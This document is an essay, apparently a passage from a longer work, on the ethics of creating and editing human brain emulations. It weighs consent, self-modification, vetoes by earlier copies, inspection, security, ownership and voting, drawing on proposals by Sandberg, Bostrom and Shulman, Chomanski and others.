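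Bales also objects to the origin of the desires. He accepts that outside causes shape everyone's desires, and he doubts that a creator god would necessarily impair our autonomy by designing us. He objects when a maker gives someone desires because they serve the maker, and so treats her as a tool. This objection would apply even to a robot that loves laundry and never thinks about its owner.

Bales borrows a story from the philosopher Alfred Mele to show that history can matter. Ann is a hard-working graduate student, and Beth is a more relaxed one. Their dean hypnotises Beth until she is Ann's psychological twin in the relevant respects. Ann still seems autonomous, but Beth does not. If that is right, Petersen cannot assume that identical people are equally free.

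However, the dean replaced values that Beth already had, and a new mind has none to replace. Petersen warns against confusing the creation of a desire with brainwashing a person who has contrary desires. Bales therefore also has to assume that autonomy depends partly on how people relate to one another, so that someone can lose autonomy by being another person's instrument. He acknowledges that this assumption is controversial, so the dispute over new minds seems unresolved. But Beth's story applies directly to an emulation whose employer edits her values.

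Bales concludes that there is a moral reason not to create willing servants, though other reasons might outweigh it. Schwitzgebel broadly agrees but bases his objection on self-respect. Schwitzgebel also cites Bartek Chomanski, who objects that designers of servile minds would show the vice of manipulativeness. This objection could hold even if the servants lost nothing, because it concerns the designer's character.

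### A copied brain arrives with values

Someone who wants a faithful emulation of the accountant cannot create her in Petersen's sense. By the time of the scan, she has spent forty years working out what she cares about, so a designer cannot give her a first set of desires. The designer can still choose a different person to scan, reason with the emulation or alter her.

Selection holds up best against all these arguments. If the accountant has always liked contracts, she came to like them much as Second Probe came to be interested in the sun, and nobody gave her that liking for a host's benefit. She also loves her daughter and has opinions of her own, so she isn't the mere servant that Bales describes. Her host runs her because her tastes are convenient, but employers usually choose people for what they already enjoy. Selection becomes more like design if the host makes a thousand copies,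 gives each one different experiences and keeps only the most contented for further copying, much as breeders produced the Labrador.

Even a well-chosen original was willing only under the conditions she knew. She could enjoy working on contracts in an office, with a salary and free evenings, without agreeing to let a host pause and copy her. Although she had forty years to explore her values as a human being, she had no time to consider what she would want as software. If the value-openness requirement applies to her emulation, the emulation should have time to consider this after waking.

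A short-lived copy is a harder case. An emulation who cheerfully ends after an hour of checking leases looks much like the probe that dies for a can of soda. But she may sincerely think of ending as forgetting an hour, as Hanson expects most emulations would. In that case she does not undervalue her life, because she believes it will continue in the other copies. Whether she lacks self-respect then depends partly on whether that belief is reasonable and how she formed it. If she reached it by reading philosophy before her scan, it is her own in a way it would not be if her host had installed it.

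Persuading an emulation respects her judgement as long as she is free to remain unpersuaded. A host who can roll her back to an earlier state can take away that freedom by erasing each failed conversation and trying another argument until one works. She would remember only the conversation that convinced her.

Editing puts her in Beth's position, so Petersen's defence of creation does not cover it. A designer might try to avoid this by editing the scan before first running it. No running emulation would have had the old desire, so the designer could claim to have created a willing mind rather than altered an unwilling one. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) notes a similar difficulty about training AI systems. Such a system cannot be made without training, so training it is not straightforwardly altering a being who already has moral status.

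Petersen's reply that nobody is worse off depends on a different button producing a different person. It is much weaker for an emulation, because a scan records a particular person and the designer could have run it unedited. If the designer changes only how easily the accountant gets bored, she can reasonably say that she could have woken up without the change, since almost everything else about her is the same. The reply becomes more plausible as the edit gets larger, because a big enough change might produce someone who could not otherwise have existed. But it would be strange if a designer could escape blame by making a larger edit. If the edit did produce someone else, the original person would have the complaint, because she volunteered to go on living and the designer used her brain to make somebody else.

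### Consent to a process that produces consent

A company might instead try to make an emulation agree to her treatment. Bradley and Saad reject this for Emma, the composite emulation in their story, because of what they call a start-up problem. If Emma agrees to be trained only because of the training, her agreement comes too late to authorise it. They also reject the comparison with Sun Probe and Petersen's servants, because OpenMind can't write Emma's values into her at the beginning, which is why it trains her for so long.

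Bradley and Saad have other doubts about her consent. She cannot give informed consent to a process that depends on deceiving her. Her mind also changes so much that agreement at one stage does not show that she would agree at the next. And since the treatment would normally be very harmful and mostly benefits others, they would require stronger evidence of consent than usual, just as the standard is higher for someone donating a kidney to a stranger than for a patient receiving routine treatment.

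An emulation of one adult need not face the start-up problem, because the original person can accept or refuse a proposed change before the scan. Because the accountant already has values of her own, a designer cannot simply create a willing mind, but she can give consent that the designer did not produce.

### Two accountants with less boredom

Suppose the accountant, who finds leases boring, volunteers for a scan and asks the designer to make the emulation 30% less prone to boredom. The designer explains the risks, including the risk that the emulation will miss suspicious clauses, and makes the change before running the emulation. The emulation wakes up and remembers asking for the change.

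Suppose instead that the original never hears about the change. The designer makes the same 30% reduction because bored accountants work slowly, and the copy wakes up surprised to find work on leases pleasant. The modelled brains in the two cases could be almost identical apart from the memory of one conversation, and both emulations might sincerely say that they like their work.

The volunteer made her request before the edit could influence her. She had her own reason for it and decided how large the change should be, so she is like a patient waking from an operation she chose. The comparison is weaker if an emulation is a different person from her original, because one adult can't normally consent for another. Even then, the emulation inherits the values behind the request and can judge whether she would have made it herself.

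The other copy has only the designer's reason for the change, which is that it makes her more useful. She closely resembles Beth, whose dean wanted a more productive student. If nobody tells her about the edit, she may also wrongly believe that she gradually came to like leases, whereas Sun Probe knows how it got its desires.

Many real cases would probably fall between these two. For example, the original might sign a contract that allows "reasonable adjustments" without mentioning boredom. That would be closer to the unrequested edit, since she could not have weighed a change that nobody described to her. Even a specific request for a 30% reduction does not permit a 60% one, or allow her employer to double her hours because she no longer minds.

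A right to reverse the change later would help both emulations. The volunteer could correct a misjudgement if, for example, she discovered that boredom used to prompt her to stop work and call her daughter. The other copy would gain control over her boredom from then on, but the designer would still have made the original decision without her, and she would not get back the months she had spent working in that state.

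She might also never use the right, because someone who is no longer bored has little reason to want boredom back. To address this, her host could restore the old setting for a subjective week, leave her memories alone, and ask her which setting she prefers, then ask again with the boredom reduced. If she chose the reduction both times, her preference would not depend on the edit. If she chose it only while the edit was active, the answer she gave at her old setting should count for more, because nobody had tampered with that setting. The volunteer's case would be less clear, since she asked for the edit while she still had her full capacity for boredom, and a dull week might simply remind her why she asked.

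The test has limits, because months of enjoying work on leases would leave habits that restoring the setting does not remove. The right would also be worth little if the host could reverse the edit only by rolling her back to an earlier state, or if the host stopped running her once she chose to have it reversed. Waking the copy unedited and asking her first would be simpler, but the host might then have to keep running an accountant who finds leases dull.

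## Rules proposed for making, owning and hosting emulations

A host that has promised to keep running an emulated accountant who finds leases dull will be tempted to break its promise. She could do little to stop it, so she would need rules that somebody else enforces. Philosophers and neuroscientists have proposed rules for most stages of an emulation's life, from the decision to make one to the division of property among its copies. Nearly all are meant to protect emulations from other people. Few cover what an emulation may do to itself, so we often have to infer that from rules written for another purpose.

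### Before anyone makes an emulation

Researchers will emulate animals before people, partly because virtual mice might replace living ones in experiments. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) accepts that the moral status of an emulated animal is uncertain and proposes a principle of analogy for judging how people treat it. He suggests in IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015) that an experiment too painful for a living mouse may also be too painful for an emulated one. The analogy rests on his "principle of assuming the most", under which researchers should treat an emulation as if it could have the same mental properties as the original. In a talk reported in Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, he proposed giving virtual mice virtual painkillers.

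The argument for assuming the most is that giving painkillers to a virtual mouse that feels nothing wastes only a little effort, while withholding them from one that feels pain may hurt it again in every run. Following the principle sacrifices more when it rules out an experiment altogether, since a treatment for people may depend on the result. Researchers would also still need living animals. Sandberg pointed out in the talk that virtual mice can replace real ones only once the models are accurate, and that making them accurate will probably take experiments on real mice.

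It is hard to say how simple a model must be before the principle stops applying. Sandberg worries about CyberChild, Rodney Cotterill's model of an infant, which had only 21 neurons in each brain region. He explains in a blog post, *Ethics of brain emulations, New Scientist edition*, that its many connected regions make it more meaningful as an organism than some far larger models. A law that required ethical review only above a million neurons would not cover it. He also warns that once an institution has decided that a model doesn't matter morally, its staff will have reasons not to reconsider, because changing their minds would bring work and conflict. An ethics committee should therefore probably review a project before it starts.

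Under the principle, a committee considering a human emulation would assume that the emulated accountant can feel and want whatever her original could. The principle does not settle whether she may edit herself. If the committee extends the analogy, she should have roughly the same freedom over her mind as people have over theirs, which leads back to the arguments about cognitive liberty.

In 2021 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a global moratorium on research into AI consciousness. According to Gizmodo, he had argued in 2003 that the first conscious machines might resemble infants deliberately engineered to have cognitive and emotional deficits. They would suffer from those deficits, he argued, and nobody on an ethics committee would represent them. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, observes that arguments of this kind apply to any method of creating artificial consciousness,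 including emulation. Nearly all governments would have to enforce such a moratorium, or researchers could move to a country that didn't.

Patrick Butlin and Theodoros Lappas reject the moratorium in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*. They think research could help developers build useful systems that aren't conscious and reduce suffering in any that are. They also think companies might create conscious AI by accident while trying to improve performance, so a ban on studying consciousness would not prevent the harm. Their example is Perceiver, an AI architecture whose designers unintentionally included some elements of a global workspace, a mechanism that one leading theory links to consciousness. The argument about accidental creation is much weaker for emulations, because scanning and rebuilding a whole human brain would be a deliberate project.

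Instead of a moratorium, Butlin and Lappas want research organisations to commit themselves publicly to five principles:

- They should study AI consciousness mainly to prevent mistreatment and to understand its benefits and risks.
- They should develop conscious systems only if this serves those aims and they have effective ways to minimise suffering.
- They should proceed in phases and consult outside experts before moving on.
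- They should share what they learn, but keep it from people who might build and mistreat conscious systems.
- They should not make overconfident claims about consciousness.

Butlin and Lappas wrote these principles for AI, but the third suits emulation well. A team would have to understand its emulated fish before starting on a mouse, and would need outside advice before going from a monkey to a person. They also doubt that anyone could now justify widely deploying systems that are probably conscious. By that standard, a firm could not sell a thousand copies of the accountant. The organisation would make the decision itself, though funders could require it to follow the principles. None of the five principles mentions self-modification, but Butlin and Lappas advise raising a system's capabilities gradually, which would count against letting an emulation add a module to her brain overnight.

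The Carboncopies Foundation, which wants emulation to succeed, is drafting its own rules. Its *Ethics Framework* has four core themes: personal identity, moral status, fair access, and safety and oversight. The foundation invites comments on the framework, and anyone can submit an ethical concern for its ethics team to review, using a form on the web page *Ethics of Whole Brain Emulation*. Critics can raise objections this way but can't stop a project. Self-modification is not one of the four themes, though a serious treatment of identity or oversight would have to address it.

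### What a volunteer can agree to

A board that reviews the first human emulation will probably begin with the volunteer's consent. Feygin and colleagues would follow the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's ethical principles for medical research. Because the declaration covers identifiable human data as well as people, they think it arguably covers research on the emulation too. That might protect the emulation even if no court regarded her as a person. But it would protect her as the volunteer's data, so the right to refuse might belong to the volunteer.

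Feygin and colleagues also compare the volunteer with donors to the Human Genome Project, who could not later withdraw their DNA sequences from its public database. The project recruited a large group of donors so that nobody could tell whose DNA was whose. A person whose brain is the model for a famous emulation can't have that anonymity, and neither can people who told her their secrets. Feygin and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers consider extending informed consent and aftercare to her close relatives. If relatives' consent were strictly required, an estranged brother could prevent her scan. It might be enough to tell relatives what the scan could reveal and to stop staff from looking at those memories.

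Feygin and colleagues ask whether an emulation must fulfil a contract that her original signed, but do not answer. If the law treats an emulated accountant as the same person as her original, she is bound by the contract and keeps the original's savings, but if it treats her as someone new, she has neither. An employer would prefer that the contract bind her while the savings pass to the original's heirs, and legislators should not allow that combination. The answer also affects self-modification, since the original may have given up in the contract any right to edit the model.

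In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) offer very tentative propositions about emulations and other AI systems. They think nobody should make a mind work without its informed consent if it is able to give it, but that consent does not reliably protect even minds as capable as human adults. If employers want compliant workers, one unusually compliant individual could copy herself into an enormous exploited class whose members had all agreed to their conditions. A rule about consent would therefore need to come with rules about pay, hours or the number of copies.

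### Versions that wake up damaged

The first attempts at a human emulation may produce someone who is confused or in distress. In his New York talk, Sandberg said emulations might have rights "yet have existences not worth experiencing", or be unable to express their wishes. He asked when the people responsible should switch off such an emulation and whether they should store it indefinitely instead, but he did not settle either question.

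Bostrom and Shulman offer a partial answer in their advice about today's most advanced AI systems. They recommend that developers permanently store a system's full state when they shut it down, so that someone could later revive it and improve its existence. They suggest that spending about 0.1% of the budget on storage may be reasonable. Shutting down and storing a damaged emulation would stop its distress immediately and keep open the possibility of repair.

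If storing the whole state costs too much, Bostrom and Shulman propose that developers keep enough information to reconstruct it exactly, including the starting model and every input it received. But reconstructing an emulation's final state would require running her through the same experiences again, and Bostrom and Shulman also hold that two runs of one program produce twice as much experience as one. Anyone who wanted to rescue her would first have to repeat any distress she had suffered. A rule for emulations should therefore require developers to store the full final state.

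When a patient can't make decisions, hospitals turn to relatives or a court-appointed guardian. An emulation too damaged to decide for herself would need a similar guardian who did not work for the laboratory. The guardian might have to approve an edit to relieve her pain. This would not be self-modification, but a complete ban on parameter changes would still prevent it and could leave her worse off.

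### Editing and vetoes

The Gizmodo article's author presented the most permissive set of rules at a conference at Harvard in 2010. It would give emulations the right not to be shut down, experimented on or altered against their will. They could choose whether to copy themselves and could keep their mental states private. They would also have "full and unhindered access" to their own source code, an unusually direct provision for self-modification. The author adds in the article that some restrictions would be needed to reduce certain risks, such as emulations enslaving their own copies.

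"Source code" is slightly misleading here, because two emulated people could run on the same program, just as two documents can be opened in the same word processor. The data recording the accountant's neurons and connections distinguish her from other emulated people. A right of access to the program would let her study how the simulator works, which its owner may regard as a trade secret, but she could edit herself only with access to the data. A law should therefore name the data explicitly.

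Bostrom and Shulman are more cautious. They expect digital minds to benefit from being able to change themselves, for example by breaking a habit, keeping a promise or enjoying life more, but they also see risks. Someone might make a mistaken edit that removes her wish to reverse it, or give in to pressure from an employer, a church or her family. A government might force people to become loyal. They suggest possible safeguards, including stricter standards of consent and restrictions on certain kinds of modification, which they do not specify. They would particularly avoid early, permanent changes that could remove the will to undo them.

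One of their safeguards has an earlier version of the same mind review an edit. The accountant would save her state on Monday and make an edit that night. A week later the host would start the saved version, who would look at how the edited accountant had worked and behaved, then approve or veto the change. This has an advantage over asking the edited accountant, because the edit cannot have influenced the saved version.

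This procedure raises its own problems. The judge becomes a second person as soon as she wakes, and she may not want to stop after giving her verdict. If she vetoes the edit, the edited accountant may object to losing either the change or her memory of the week. It is also unclear which earlier version should judge a long series of edits. If the version just before each edit judges it, a gradual drift in values could go unnoticed. But if the first version judges every edit, a woman's forty-year-old self could control her at three hundred. The first version could instead serve as a witness, with an independent panel making the final decision.

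### Copies, backups and speed

Copying and backing up emulations makes death harder to define. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg describes "partial deaths", in which an emulation is destroyed and then restored from a backup that lacks the latest memories. These seem less bad to him than ordinary death, which irreversibly ends a person's experience and identity. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) similarly argues that deleting an emulated brain is as revolting as it sounds if no other copy exists.

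A law that protected only the last copy would still let a host erase months of an emulation's life. If the host saved the accountant at 10 p.m., ran her at 400 times human speed and deleted her at 8 a.m., a copy would still exist, but it would lack 167 days of her life. Even a rule that limited losses to one day would allow this if it measured the day by an office clock. Legislators would have to set the limit in subjective time and make an exception for an emulation who wanted to forget something.

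Sandberg has also asked whether emulations should have time-rate rights, which would let an emulation insist on running in real time so that she can deal properly with people outside. A host that wanted to save money could run the accountant at a hundredth of human speed, and her daughter's first 18 years would then seem to her to last about 66 days. Running her very fast would also isolate her, because she would wait subjective weeks for a reply to a simple question. A right to real time would prevent both problems, but somebody would have to pay for the hardware. It would not entitle her to any other speed.

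### Inspectors and representatives

Bostrom and Shulman argue that to enforce these rules, society would need to monitor any hardware capable of running digital minds, including privately owned machines. They compare the inspectors to the services that protect children from abuse, because a host could create, imprison or alter a mind without anyone outside noticing. Some rules might even have to cover private thoughts, since an advanced mind could create other conscious minds within itself and mistreat them. An emulation with enough added to its brain might be able to do this, although an ordinary one presumably could not.

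This is hard to reconcile with the right to conceal one's mental states. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a digital inspector with full access that reports any crime and then forgets the visit, like the inspectors Shulman proposed for rival states. If its code were public, everyone could check how it worked, but they would still need to confirm that the host's machine was running the published version. An inspector with moral status would also lose part of its life each time it forgot a visit, so the law should use an inspector without experiences if one can do the job.

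Bostrom and Shulman recommend that, for now, at least the largest AI organisations appoint someone to represent the interests of digital minds. The role could begin as part of one employee's job and become more independent over time, with government regulation later. In 2023 they thought it was too early to call for regulation, and they worried that if only the most ethical developers adopted strict rules, those developers would fall behind their competitors. A company that made emulations could use the same arrangement, but its welfare officer would depend on the company for her salary. She could object if it planned to sell the accountant with an untested edit, but she would have no power to stop the sale.

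The accountant would probably prefer to speak for herself, but she would need a representative while paused, because a paused emulation cannot object to anything, including the length of the pause. The representative would need the authority to restart her and ask what she wants.

### Why Chomanski puts institutions before individual ethics

All these arrangements depend on officials, companies or representatives behaving reasonably well, and Chomanski makes this the centre of his argument. He starts from Nicholas Vrousalis's definition of vulnerability, under which one person is vulnerable to another if she lacks something she needs to flourish and can get it only from him, and he is free to withhold it. Chomanski treats these conditions as matters of degree, so she becomes less vulnerable if more people can supply what she needs, if she needs it less, or if the supplier has less freedom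 to refuse. By this measure an emulation is like a small child, because other people control her entire world, but the emulation's dependence may never end.

Chomanski tests whether it is wrong to make someone so vulnerable by imagining a genie who makes an offer to a man called Balthasar. One of many frozen embryos can grow into a child with a good chance of a decent life, but the child will carry an implant that lets Balthasar change its moods, intelligence and personality, or kill it at once. Chomanski thinks it is permissible for Balthasar to accept if everyone in that world always acts justly, since he will never misuse the implant, but wrong if nearly everyone is cruel. The implant and the child's dependence are the same in both worlds, so the moral difference must lie in what Balthasar and others are likely to do with their power.

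Most people are somewhere between these extremes, so Chomanski infers that the ethics of making emulations depends largely on institutions that give selfish people reasons to behave well, and that still work when selfish people run them. He is therefore sceptical of several obvious solutions. Interest groups might capture a government body that licensed the makers of emulations. Inspectors could work like child protection services, but he cites studies that found no effect of those services' investigations on children's wellbeing. Ethics boards could review the research, but there is little solid evidence about how well they protect people now. Voters could hold officials to account, but most know little about policy and might not care about emulations.

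Chomanski proposes relying on competition instead. If emulations can earn money, they will pay for protection, and agencies will compete to provide it. Agencies would have a reason to look for mistreated emulations, who could become new customers. Countries could also compete for emulations if emulations could choose their citizenship and pay taxes where conditions were best. If an emulation is the same person as her original, the original could hire an agency before the scan.

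Chomanski gives evidence that central institutions often work badly, but he does not show that competing agencies would work better, and he calls his own proposals schematic. An emulation whose wage barely covered her hardware would have little left to pay for protection, and one who woke up confused could not earn anything. Emulated animals can't sign contracts, so Chomanski suggests letting other people sue on their behalf and keep some of the damages. This might also help damaged human emulations, though he recognises that it would give plaintiffs a reason to want abuse to happen.

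An agency also could not move the accountant if her current host had the only copy of her files and refused to release them. Somebody with authority over the host would have to force the release, which would bring back the central power that Chomanski hoped to rely on less. Once she moved, her new agency would have the same control over her that the old host had.

Competition could also weaken the rules that protect everyone else. Countries eager for taxpayers might offer emulations good protection from their hosts and very loose limits on editing themselves. An emulated accountant who wanted a dangerous edit could move to a country that allowed it. Countries might agree on a minimum standard for such edits and still compete over everything else.

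### When the host's computers are not secure

One remedy for vulnerability is to keep copies of the accountant with several hosts, which makes her less dependent on each host but more exposed to theft. If each of three hosts has a one-in-ten chance of refusing to run her, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all three refuse is one in a thousand. But if each host has a 5% chance of a break-in that exposes her files, using three hosts instead of one raises the chance of exposure from 5% to about 14%.

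Stealing an emulation would do more harm than stealing most software. The accountant could change a stolen password, but she can't change her brain to make a stolen copy useless. Bostrom and Shulman say pirating a digital mind could amount to kidnapping. The thief could also test thousands of threats or arguments on the stolen copy until one worked, then use it on every other copy of her. Countries would be tempted to attack too, since an attacker who replaced a digital population could take over its computers undamaged.

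People who hope to survive through emulation already fear having their minds run on an operating system controlled by somebody with other interests. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people working on the long-term preservation of patients for possible revival, mentions this fear and notes that it may be greater for those who believe the emulation would be them.

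Sandberg proposes strict privacy for emulations, with legal protection or ownership of the hardware they run on, which is "in a sense their physical bodies". The passage, which Chomanski quotes, also mentions encrypted simulation and tamper-resistant hardware. Such encryption would let a host run an emulation without being able to read it, though present methods slow computation enormously. It would also largely prevent the host from deliberately editing the emulation's brain, since the host could not tell what it was changing. The host could still pause the emulation, copy it or replace it with an earlier version, because none of these requires reading the file. Preventing them would require other protection, such as a tamper-resistant counter used to block outdated saves from starting.

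Security also affects how openly researchers should work. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that emulation would be comparatively safe if people could enforce property rights in computing time, but that it could destabilise world politics if computing time were easy to steal. If the computers that run emulations can be kept secure, publishing the methods and software would make the technology safer. If insecurity is deep and unavoidable, publishing may make it more dangerous. They tentatively think that secure computers are more likely, so they favour open research and free software.

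They presumably distinguish the two cases because of theft. When computers are secure, open software lets outsiders find its faults and makes it harder for one company or government to monopolise emulation, but when computers are insecure, anyone who can break into a data centre can use the same software to run stolen minds on hijacked machines. Butlin and Lappas's advice to withhold full technical details of a system believed to be conscious fits the second case better. The two positions are partly compatible, because a team could publish its simulator but keep every brain scan secret, so that a thief would still need to obtain a mind to run.

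Eckersley and Sandberg also argue that emulation would be safer if it arrived sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. That advice has become less useful since 2014, because computers have become much faster and nobody has emulated a human brain. They give a weaker argument for scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, which would increase the initial number of emulations. An emulation whose brain nobody understood would have trouble modifying itself usefully.

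Almost all of the accountant's other protections depend on security. Even if she had a legal right to approve all edits, a lock on her files and an earlier self with a veto, an intruder with full control of the host's machine could get around all three. The intruder might also alter her so that she never complained. A regulator that gave her rights over her own mind would therefore also have to set security standards for hosts.

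### Ownership, votes and existing law

An emulation needs a scan, a simulator and hardware, and each may have a different owner. The scan might belong to the person who was scanned, her heirs or the laboratory, the simulator to a software company, and the hardware to a data centre. If an emulation owned only her scan, the software company could end her licence and leave her with a file that nothing could run. A law could require the company to license its simulator, for a reasonable fee, to any emulation who depends on it. Few emulations could afford to buy hardware, so most would need something like a tenant's rights, including notice before a host shuts them down and time to move.

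Bostrom and Shulman suggest that related copies of an emulation might share rights and responsibilities, including intellectual property rights. They also think the law may have to limit an individual copy's ability to sell the valuable skills it contains, because otherwise nobody will pay to train such minds. Such a limit would affect an accountant who improved her own brain and wanted to sell it to another firm. If she sold it, the thousand copies who shared most of that brain could lose their jobs. A share of the price might compensate them, but giving each one a veto would make the sale almost impossible.

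Voting is a more serious problem because emulations could be copied exactly, easily and quickly, as Shulman and Bostrom point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. If a candidate started with one loyal emulated supporter and the number of supporters doubled every day, they could outvote an electorate of ten million on the 24th day. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that societies would have to change the rule of one person, one vote, or regulate the making of minds that reliably support a cause. A universal basic income would need limits on reproduction for much the same reason.

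Dividing one vote among all copies of the same original would remove the incentive to make copies for their votes, but it would be unfair to copies who had lived apart for fifty years and now disagreed about everything. Each copy could instead receive a full vote after, say, 18 calendar years. A candidate who made copies to win votes would have to wait, and the copies would have time to form their own opinions. Property is easier to divide when someone chooses to copy herself, because she can decide beforehand how to split her savings. If a thief or her employer copies her without permission, dividing her savings would punish her for someone else's act, so the copier should have to support the new copy.

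Existing rules written for other technologies address a few of these questions. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to require the law to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. In November 2025 UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology, which mainly concerns technologies that record from nervous systems or act on them. Both could apply to recordings that a laboratory makes while the original is alive. It is much less clear whether a running emulation has brain activity in the sense meant in either text, and no court has had to decide.

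Idaho and Utah have moved in the opposite direction by denying legal personhood to artificial intelligence. A court there would have to decide whether a copied human brain counts as artificial intelligence or as the continuation of a human being who already had legal rights. If it decided the copy was artificial intelligence, the accountant could not own her hardware, hire a protection agency or sue her host in her own name. Her original could reduce this danger by placing money, hardware and encryption keys in a trust before the scan, with human trustees instructed to follow the emulation's wishes. She would then depend on the trustees, but they would not be her employer.

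The table compares the main proposals on each of the five kinds of change. An asterisk marks an inference. The table omits Carboncopies' four themes because they don't distinguish between kinds of change.

| Proposal | Ordinary reconfiguration | Run-time settings | Parameter changes | Structural changes | Value changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg's principles and protections | Free, as for the original* | Protection from illicit copying and erasure | Painkillers for virtual animals; human limits for people* | Human limits* | Human limits* |
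| Metzinger's moratorium | Never arises* | Never arises* | Never arises* | Never arises* | Never arises* |
| Butlin and Lappas's principles | Free, with monitoring* | Few copies and limited running time* | Small steps* | Small steps, after outside advice* | Outside advice first* |
| The list in Gizmodo | Free* | Her choice on copying and shutdown | Her choice* | Her choice, short of dangerous growth* | Her choice* |
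| Bostrom and Shulman's propositions | Free unless her thoughts harm other minds* | Regulated copying; stored final states* | Earlier self may veto* | Earlier self may veto* | Earlier self may veto; special caution if irreversible* |
| Chomanski's competing agencies | Free* | She can leave a bad host | Set by the country she chooses* | Set by the country she chooses* | Set by the country she chooses* |
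| Eckersley and Sandberg on security | No limit* | Safer if computing time is hard to steal | Only on a secure host* | Only on a secure host* | Only on a secure host* |
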